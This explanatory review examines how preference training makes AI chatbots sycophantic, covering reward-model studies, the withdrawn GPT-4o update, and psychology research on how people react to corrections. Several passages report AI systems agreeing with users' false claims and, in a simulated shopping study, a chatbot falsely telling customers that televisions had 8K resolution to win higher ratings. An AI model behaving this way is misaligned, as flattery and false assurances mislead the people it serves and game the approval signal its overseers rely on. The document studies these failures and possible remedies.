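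But no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. A 56% chance of winning corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.24, far smaller than the 0.8 in the example. With a disagreement penalty of 0.24 and the same 0.5 for quality, the trained model would give the correction 93% of the time. If raters couldn't tell that the correction was better, it would get no credit for quality, and the model would give it only 8% of the time. So a small penalty is enough to suppress corrections that raters can't judge.

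Sharma and colleagues also wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, and asked crowd-workers to choose between a correction with an explanation and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. The crowd-workers were judging replies to someone else's misconception and couldn't look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot, scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. When the correction came without an explanation, the reward model scored the agreeing answer higher 95% of the time across all the misconceptions. The researchers had picked each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts, so these answers were unusually hard for a correction to beat.

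When Sharma and colleagues used that reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers were less likely to repeat a user's mistake, such as naming the wrong author of a poem. But this kind of sycophancy increased during the reinforcement learning that used the same reward model to produce Claude 2.

The lean towards agreement varies considerably. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a weak one in three collections of choices, using an AI grader to compare how agreeable the preferred and rejected answers were.

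| Who chose | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd-workers acting as the user (HH-RLHF) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Visitors to a public comparison site (Chatbot Arena) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When the two answers differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. In the worked example, an agreeing answer of equal quality would win 69% of the time. The averages from the collections don't measure the disagreement penalty exactly, because the answers also differed in quality and agreeing was often right.

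When users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, raters in the two collections had opposite preferences. Chatbot Arena's visitors preferred the more agreeable answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The Community Alignment annotators preferred the less agreeable answer more often, by 2.3 points. Perhaps people mind contradiction more when they have asked the question themselves, as Chatbot Arena's visitors do. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* contains the similar conjecture that letting the person who wrote the prompt also rate the answers makes the trained model more sycophantic. The collections differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show whether that explains the gap.

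A model can learn sycophancy from raters' choices even if raters rarely reward it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if most users' claims are correct, raters will reward agreement for good reasons, and a reward model may learn to favor agreement in general. It could then favor agreeing with users who are wrong.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia tested whether reward models favor responses that agree with the user over responses that correct them. They took questions with known answers, added a user's tentative wrong answer or a challenge to the model's first reply, and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. On those prompts, sycophancy rose as the researchers chose the highest-scoring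 response from a larger set. On the other prompts, the same procedure reduced sycophancy.

This is good evidence for Step 3 of the argument, because the direction of the reward predicted the direction of the change. It may also help explain why the three models that Yang and colleagues tracked were about as sycophantic, on average, after preference training as before it. Increases on some prompts can cancel decreases on others. But the average reward doesn't always predict the change, because under strong optimisation a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high scores can dominate even where corrections score better on average.

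Replacing human raters with AI models doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, had three AI models rank answers according to Anthropic's published principles, which discourage sycophancy. They then estimated how much each of 89 features affected the rankings. Sycophancy raised an answer's ranking with one model, made almost no difference with another and lowered it with the third.

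Instructions to an AI judge can also introduce the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to make a judge reward agreement, such as empathy and social harmony, and trained a small model against scoring rules that either emphasised or suppressed them. After 1,000 steps, the versions trained with the values emphasised agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often. Values chosen at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

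### The GPT-4o update

The sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-documented case in a widely used product. The update added users' clicks to OpenAI's weighted reward signals, and was also meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy down.

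A modest change in weights could do this. Suppose the main signal favours the correction by 0.5 and clicks count against it by 0.8. If clicks have 30% of the weight, the correction leads by 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.11, and with β at 0.1 the trained model gives it 75% of the time. If clicks have 45% of the weight, the correction trails by 0.085 and the model gives it only 30% of the time. OpenAI did not give its real weights.

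None of OpenAI's tests before it released the update measured sycophancy, and its general tests of behaviour looked good. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users in the trial had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision. User approval had also helped to shape the model, so the trial was poorly suited to catching a fault that approval had caused. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's first statement, in which OpenAI admitted to having "focused too much on short-term feedback".

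OpenAI's account is evidence that developers can accidentally train a model to be sycophantic, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the clicks, because several parts of the training changed at once. The company also called its diagnosis an early assessment.

### Simulated users with beliefs of their own

Researchers sometimes have another AI model play the user instead of collecting ratings from real people. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated customers who asked a shopping chatbot about products. A customer might need an 8K television, but only the chatbot could see which televisions were 8K. The customer rated the conversation from 1 to 5 before finding out whether the purchase met the requirement.

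The researchers separately scored how well the customer had really done. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. As they trained the chatbot on the immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while this score fell below zero, so the training would have looked like a success if they had recorded only satisfaction. The trained chatbot told customers that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't.

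A simulated user for studying corrections needs separate variables for belief and satisfaction, each with its own rule for how an answer changes it. Suppose a user is 70% sure of a false claim and would rate an agreeing answer 4 out of 5. In the first row below, a correction lowers belief by 15 points and satisfaction by one point. In the second, belief depends on satisfaction, so an annoyed user becomes five points more certain of the claim. In the third, satisfaction depends on belief, so a user who has changed their mind gives an extra point.

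| Design of the simulated user | Belief after the correction | Rating of the correction | What the developer would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rules | 55% | 3 | Correcting helps but costs approval |
| Satisfaction drives belief | 75% | 3 | Correcting backfires |
| Belief drives satisfaction | 55% | 5 | Approval is a safe guide |

In the second design, the programmer has assumed the backfire effect, so the simulation can't be evidence for it. A developer who relied on the simulation would train the chatbot to avoid corrections to protect users' beliefs. The third design hides the disagreement penalty. It would also reward a chatbot for persuading a user of something false, because any change of mind raises the rating.

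A message's rating and its effect on people's beliefs may be related. For instance, the students in Bardolph and Coulson's study moved further towards arguments they had rated highly. But a developer should estimate how strong the link is from experiments that measure both outcomes. People may also discount a chatbot's flattery, which would affect how far its agreement moves their beliefs.

Some simulations already track either ratings or beliefs. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the simulated user privately rates each answer from 1 to 5 before replying. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) tracks simulated users' beliefs over 100 rounds of conversation. With a chatbot that was sycophantic 80% of the time, some users became confident of the truth and others of a falsehood. This kind of simulation can show how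 a sycophantic chatbot affects beliefs, but the users would also have to give ratings for it to show whether approval training would produce such a chatbot.

Separate variables are useful only if they behave like real people's. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which simulated users were too cooperative and simulated participants answered questions more accurately than people do. An overly cooperative user would probably make the disagreement penalty look too small, and one who already knew the answer would accept corrections too easily. *MIMESIS* (2026), a user simulator for training AI agents, was explicitly trained to reproduce awkward habits, such as changing requirements halfway through, rather than relying on imitation alone. Simulators may also need explicit training to reproduce stubborn beliefs.

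### Changing the raters, the timing or the reward

The simplest remedy is to have someone other than the user rate the answers. An independent rater has no stake in the user's claim, so the disagreement penalty should shrink. But the crowd-workers in Sharma and colleagues' experiment were independent and still struggled with the hardest misconceptions. Expert raters should help most with those, while adding more non-experts may not help if they share the same misconception. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) similarly warns that shared working conditions can bias many raters in the same direction, so checking whether they agree won't reveal the problem. Experts also can't settle matters of taste or tell from an answer alone whether the user understood it.

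Another remedy is to delay the rating until the user knows how things turned out. Liang and colleagues trained a second chatbot on ratings that simulated customers gave after learning whether a product met their needs. They then tested both chatbots with 200 people, who were assigned requirements and rated the chatbot before and after learning the outcome.

| Result with real people | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
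|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| How well they really did (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings barely distinguished the chatbots, although one had left people much worse off. This is strong evidence for delaying ratings when the outcome soon becomes clear. It is less direct evidence about corrections, because most of the harm came from false assurances about products, not from reluctance to contradict people. In the worked example, if a user's annoyance at a correction faded from 0.8 to 0.2 before they rated it, the correction would lead by 0.3 and the trained model would give it 95% of the time. But many users never learn whether a chatbot was right about a quarrel or a historical date.

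Developers could also ask users how likely a claim is before and after the conversation, using claims known to be true or false, and reward the improvement in accuracy. A common measure is the squared error. A user who is 70% sure of a false claim has an error of 0.7² = 0.49, and if a correction lowers this to 40%, the error falls to 0.16. If the agreeing answer leaves the user's belief unchanged and the developer gives the improvement of 0.33 a weight of 2, the correction's total reward goes from 0.3 below the agreeing answer's to 0.36 above it. The trained model would then give the correction 97% of the time.

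This would bring the user's belief into the calculation, but as in the backfire experiments, developers would need many users and a control group to tell real changes from noise. It would also reward a model for persuading people of whatever the developer had marked as true, including the developer's mistakes, so it suits questions about dosages and dates better than political ones.

The last option is to keep the ratings and subtract a penalty from the reward when the model agrees with a false claim. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia worked out the smallest penalty that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. In the worked example it is 0.3, which makes the two rewards equal, so the trained model corrects the user half the time, as it did before training. Removing the whole effect of disagreement would take a penalty of 0.8, and the trained model would then correct the user more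 than 99% of the time.

The penalty has to depend on whether the user is wrong. If a developer subtracted 1.5 from the score of every answer that agrees with the user, the model would learn to contradict users who were right. When the user is right, the accurate answer would normally score 1.3 higher than the inaccurate one, because it is better and also agrees with the user. With the penalty, it would score 0.2 lower, and the trained model would give it only 12% of the time.

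Gaebler and colleagues compare a model's answer with its answers to the same prompt without the user's opinion, and penalise any difference, so they don't need to know the correct answer. In their tests, models rated the same piece of writing after a user said they liked or disliked it. A stronger penalty substantially reduced the gap between the two ratings in all three models, even for kinds of text they hadn't trained on, but didn't eliminate it. The penalty would not correct a model that is wrong with or without the user's opinion. The researchers also trained on the best answers from a fixed set, so a model that generates new answers throughout training might still learn to please users in ways the scoring doesn't detect.

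OpenAI used a similar correction in GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On its prepared test conversations, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early measurements on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the new signal may not account for the whole drop. But the size of the drop suggests that developers can greatly reduce sycophancy by measuring it and training against it.

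## What disagreement can cost when beliefs do not harden

The rarity of backfire doesn't show that a developer can remove the whole disagreement penalty from training without losing anything worth keeping. A correction can make people's beliefs more accurate and still leave them less willing to vaccinate, less trusting of whoever corrected them, or less likely to come back. A correction can also be wrong, in which case it does harm by persuading them.

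Harms like these justify part of the penalty only if users' ratings reflect them. If a correction that makes people less willing to get a vaccine is rated the same as one that doesn't, training on ratings won't steer a model away from the harmful correction.

### Accepting the correction but not the vaccine

In *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion*, Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues (2014) surveyed 1,759 American parents twice in the summer of 2011. The first survey measured their attitudes to vaccines. In the second, typically 12 days later, each parent read either a text about feeding birds or one of four messages supporting the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). One message, taken almost word for word from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), explained that the evidence doesn't support a link between MMR and autism.

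The correction made parents' beliefs more accurate. Among the third with the least favourable attitudes to vaccines, the estimated share who strongly agreed that some vaccines cause autism fell from 8.9% to 5.1%, but the share who said they were very likely to give a future child the vaccine also fell, from 70% to 45%. Other parents' intentions didn't clearly change.

Nyhan and Reifler (2015), in *Does Correcting Myths about the Flu Vaccine Work?*, found the same combination among 1,000 American adults. Some read a CDC text explaining that the flu vaccine can't give people the flu, others read about the dangers of flu, and the rest read nothing. About a quarter of the sample was very or extremely worried about vaccine side effects. In this group, the correction reduced belief in the myth from 70% to 51%, but also reduced the share who said they were likely to get vaccinated from 46% to 27%.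 Among everyone else, belief in the myth fell from 39% to 27% and intentions to get vaccinated stayed about the same.

Neither result is a backfire in the sense used so far, because people moved towards the correction's conclusion. Nyhan and Reifler infer that worried people who lost one objection to the vaccine thought of others to defend their attitude. This is plausible, but neither study recorded what people were thinking. The most striking figures also came from small groups. In the flu study, the worried quarter had only about 80 people per message, and too many of them dropped out before a second survey for it to show whether the effect lasted.

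Attempts to repeat the results have been inconclusive. Haglin (2017), in *The Limitations of the Backfire Effect*, repeated the flu correction within a larger survey and reported no increase in false beliefs. The original study hadn't found one either, so we can learn little from this result about the drop in intentions. Reavis, Ebbs and colleagues (2017) tested intentions directly in *A self-affirmation exercise does not improve intentions to vaccinate among parents*. They gave the MMR correction or the text about birds to 585 parents recruited online. On a six-point scale, intention to vaccinate averaged about 5.05 with the correction and 5.07 without it, which is evidence against a general drop. However, only 38 of the parents had clearly negative attitudes to vaccines, and the correction didn't reduce belief in the autism link this time, so the experiment was a poor test of what happens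 when hostile parents accept a correction.

The evidence that corrections lower intentions to vaccinate is therefore suggestive but thin, coming from two studies that share two authors. In the flu study, intentions dropped only among worried people. In the MMR study, the drop was statistically significant among parents overall but concentrated in the third who viewed vaccines least favourably. If the effect is real, it is serious, because a correction could convince parents that the vaccine doesn't cause autism yet lead them to skip it, leaving their children less protected.

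It still does little to justify the disagreement penalty. Neither study asked people to rate the message, so nobody knows whether the people it put off were the ones who disliked it. Avoiding disagreement would not have prevented harm either. In the MMR study, photographs of children with the diseases contradicted nobody's view about autism, yet they raised strong agreement with the autism link to 12.6% in the least favourable third. A mother's story about her baby's hospital stay with measles made parents more likely to expect serious side effects from the vaccine. Ecker and colleagues later looked for such fear-driven effects in their British replication and found none. Unlike a printed text, a chatbot can also ask what else worries the parent and respond to that.

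### Doubt about true information

People who read a correction might also become more suspicious of everything else they read. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw two mock Facebook posts and then judged the accuracy of several true and false claims. Depending on the group, the posts fact-checked a claim, gave tips for spotting fake news or biased reporting, or covered misinformation as a news topic.

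In the United States, five of the six kinds of post reduced belief in false claims, but four of the six also made people more doubtful of true ones. The results in Poland were similar, except that only the fact-checks clearly reduced belief in false claims. In Hong Kong, none of the effects was statistically significant.

One of the American fact-checks, which emphasised the politician or outlet behind the claim, lowered belief in false claims by 0.352 points and belief in true ones by 0.106. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often people come across falsehoods. If both effects applied equally to every claim a person met, and misplaced doubt were as bad as misplaced belief, the gains and losses would balance when the share of false claims was

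0.106 ÷ (0.106 + 0.352) ≈ 23%

The corresponding figure for the Polish fact-check that emphasised the claim itself is about 35%. Hoes and colleagues point out that most people see far more reliable news than misinformation, so even a small rise in general doubt could outweigh the benefit. This is a fair warning about campaigns that reach everyone, but it applies less to a chatbot that disagrees only when a user has just said something false, because its corrections then go only to people who have a mistake to correct.

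The experiments were large and randomised, so they are good evidence that extra doubt occurs. But when Hoes and colleagues questioned the American participants again a week later, both the benefits and the added doubt had disappeared. No experiment here shows whether a chatbot that corrects someone every day would create lasting suspicion.

The doubt also doesn't seem specific to disagreement. The tips for spotting biased reporting contradicted no one, yet they made people in Poland, and marginally in the United States, more doubtful of true claims. General talk about misinformation may be enough to make readers wary. That would be a reason for a chatbot to correct the claim without adding a lecture on fake news, but not a reason to rate a plain correction lower.

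### Trust in whoever makes the correction

Journalists seem to lose some trust when they debunk a claim. MediaPost's *What's What?* describes two studies by Randy Stein and Caroline Meyersohn. For one study, they showed people genuine fact-checks of political or economic claims, some of which upheld the claim while others rejected it. For the other, they used genuine reports on marketing claims, such as a brand's promise that its cooking hacks would save time. Stein and Meyersohn report in Nieman Lab (2024) that people distrusted the journalists more when the article corrected a claim than when it confirmed one, and wanted more evidence before believing them.

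The marketing study is useful because few people can feel much loyalty to a brand's cooking hacks. The distrust may be partly reasonable, since someone who found a claim plausible has reason to be wary of a journalist who rejects it. Stein told PsyPost that people presumably don't mind seeing a claim debunked if they already firmly believe it is untrue.

In the chatbot experiments, people likewise trusted the disagreeing versions less. But this distrust is itself a rating, so using it to justify low ratings would be circular. It is a separate harm only if it makes people less receptive to the next correction. *Angry but Accurate* (2026), a study of people who argue against misinformation on Twitter, gives some reason to think it might. It cites earlier work in which users were far more likely to accept a correction from someone they had social ties with than from a stranger. But trust may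 not be the only reason, since friends may also phrase the correction better or know which evidence will matter.

Other results suggest that the loss is small, or exists only relative to a source that flatters people. Most of the posts that Hoes and colleagues tested had no effect on trust in journalists, scientists or other institutions. In Costello and colleagues' experiment, people whose AI argued against a conspiracy theory trusted AI more afterwards, but their trust rose less than that of people whose AI argued for one.

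There is good evidence of immediate distrust, but only indirect evidence that it weakens later corrections. A developer has a legitimate reason to care about trust, which could justify a small part of the penalty. The important outcome, however, is whether users accept accurate answers later, which a developer can measure directly. High trust is itself dangerous when a chatbot endorses users' mistakes.

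### Behaviour after a public correction

Surveys of belief can also miss what people do after someone corrects them. *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking* (Mosleh, Martel and colleagues, 2021) reports a Twitter experiment with 2,000 users who had shared false political news. According to MIT News' *Does correcting online falsehoods make matters worse?*, each had tweeted one of 11 articles that the fact-checking site Snopes had debunked. The researchers used human-looking automated accounts to reply politely that the article might not be true, with a link to Snopes.

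Over the next 24 hours, the news sources that the corrected users retweeted were about 1% less accurate. The political content they retweeted was slightly more partisan, and the language in it was about 3% more toxic. Their own tweets didn't get worse. David Rand, one of the researchers, thinks the public correction shifted people's attention from accuracy to social concerns such as embarrassment. People spend longer on their own tweets than on retweets, which may be why only the retweets got worse. The effects were slightly larger when the correcting account appeared to share the user's politics, so partisan hostility is unlikely to explain them.

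A randomised experiment on a real platform is better evidence about conduct than a survey. But the effects were small, and Mosleh and colleagues followed people for only a day. They also didn't measure whether users still believed the false article, and someone can accept a correction, feel embarrassed and carelessly retweet something worse.

A study of X, as Twitter is now called, covers a longer period. X lets contributors write Community Notes, which add context to misleading posts and appear publicly once contributors with different viewpoints agree that they are helpful. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note. They compared posts that received a public note with similar posts whose proposed notes never appeared:

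effect of the note = change in posting after a public note − change over the same period without one

A first note changed how much people posted by an estimated −0.1% (95% confidence interval −2.7% to 2.6%). The number of posts that a GPT model judged misleading didn't clearly change either. So on average the notes made people's posting neither better nor worse. This doesn't contradict the Twitter experiment, because Chuai and colleagues counted only original posts, which hadn't gotten worse in that experiment either.

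The average may hide a difference between accounts. The quarter of accounts whose earlier posts had been the most misleading posted 10.2% more after a note. Their misleading posts rose by an estimated 8.3%, but the increase was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons. Misleading posts also didn't become a larger share of what they wrote. Chuai and colleagues suggest that these users may have reacted defensively. But posts on X did not receive public notes at random, so something else could have made these accounts post more at the same time.

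Neither study justifies much of the penalty when a chatbot corrects someone in a private conversation, because nobody else sees the correction and there is less to be embarrassed about. The findings apply more directly to chatbots that reply in public. *@Grok Is This True?* counts 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that X users sent to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. A user who posts a false claim may now get a public correction from an AI because a stranger asked for one.

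### Users who stop listening

People who dislike a source can stop using it, and then they miss its later corrections. In experiments with chatbots, people said they were less willing to return to a disapproving one, and just over half said they preferred to keep talking to the one that affirmed them. But these were survey answers, and none of the experiments followed people who were free to switch to another product.

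Evidence about what people read shows that corrections often fail to reach their intended audience, but not that dislike of corrections is the reason. Nyhan reports that in the weeks before the 2016 election, fewer than half of the Americans who visited an untrustworthy website also visited a major fact-checking site. The others may never have looked for a fact-check, rather than having given up on fact-checkers after reading one they disliked.

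In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed some participants 40 political headlines, each with a button that revealed ChatGPT's verdict. About half opened nearly all the verdicts, an average of 36.7, while the rest opened an average of 7.5. The second group missed most of the corrections, but they couldn't know before clicking whether a verdict would contradict them, so they may simply not have been interested in ChatGPT's verdicts.

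People may also choose a fact-checker that suits their politics. In the data on Grok and Perplexity, users who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the opposite was true of Perplexity.

Even if corrections do drive people away, it doesn't follow that a chatbot should make fewer of them. Suppose each user makes 20 mistakes over a year, and each correction has a 5% chance of making the user leave for good. The expected number of corrections a user receives is

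(1 − (1 − 0.05 × share corrected)²⁰) ÷ 0.05

A chatbot that corrects every mistake keeps 36% of its users and gives each person who starts using it an average of 12.8 corrections. One that corrects half the mistakes keeps 60% and gives an average of 7.9. The second chatbot looks better in the company's retention figures, but its users have learned less from it.

The comparison can reverse if frequent correction makes people more likely to leave. If they had a 15% chance of leaving after each correction, the first chatbot would deliver only 6.4 corrections. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally important. If every correction uses up some goodwill, a chatbot should correct a dangerous dosage and perhaps leave a misremembered film title uncorrected.

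The clearest reason for a developer to take dislike into account is avoidance, because a low rating plausibly predicts that a user will leave. Of the possible harms from disagreement, however, avoidance has the weakest direct evidence. A company would also have to separate this reason from its own interest in keeping customers, which would exist even if the chatbot taught them nothing.

### When the objection is wrong

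Since people usually move towards messages they dislike, a chatbot that wrongly contradicts them can make their beliefs less accurate. DeVerna and colleagues showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true, and asked them either whether the headlines were accurate or whether they would share them. One group had to read verdicts by ChatGPT 3.5. The model correctly marked 18 of the 20 false headlines as false, but it also marked four of the true ones as false. Reading those four verdicts lowered belief in the headlines by 12.75 percentage points compared with a group that saw no verdicts. When the model marked a false headline as uncertain, belief in that headline rose by about nine points.

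Overall, the AI's verdicts did not improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. Human fact-checks improved it by 18 points, mainly by raising belief in true headlines. A fact-checker that focuses on catching falsehoods can miss most of that benefit.

Those error rates would matter more outside the experiment, where most headlines are true. Suppose a person sees 1,000 headlines, 900 of them true. A model that rejects 90% of the false headlines and 20% of the true ones would object correctly 90 times and wrongly 180 times, so two thirds of its objections would be mistaken. If it rejected only 1% of the true headlines, it would make nine mistaken objections, or about one in eleven. The 20% figure comes from just 20 headlines and an old model, so it is no guide to current chatbots. But any chatbot whose users are usually right must rarely reject true claims for most of its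 objections to be correct.

Newer systems still make such errors, particularly about recent events. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT neutral questions about claims it was checking, and found multiple mistakes in their answers.

People are not good at spotting bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a 2026 experiment on AI advice, the AI was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode its advice in about 39% of the trials where it was wrong and 28% of those where it was right, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad but still followed most of the bad advice. More detailed explanations didn't improve that ability.

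Wrong advice can displace knowledge that people already have. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which the AI's advice was usually wrong. People who could see the advice almost stopped answering "I don't know". When accuracy wasn't rewarded, they were more confident than people without the AI and answered more questions, but got fewer right. Some must therefore have given up a correct answer, or one they could have worked out. Paying for accuracy partly restored their caution.

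There is strong evidence that mistaken AI advice misleads people, and this cost justifies more of the low ratings than any other. When a user can see that an objection is wrong, the low rating reflects poor quality and isn't part of the disagreement penalty. When the user can't tell, some suspicion is still sensible, because a person who is usually right about a subject should expect many objections to be mistaken. But suspicious users also mark down sound corrections, and a model trained on their ratings learns to object less often instead of more accurately. How much suspicion is reasonable depends on how reliable the AI is on the subject. For example, a user may have good reason to doubt a chatbot about this morning's news but hardly any to doubt it about whether antibiotics cure colds.
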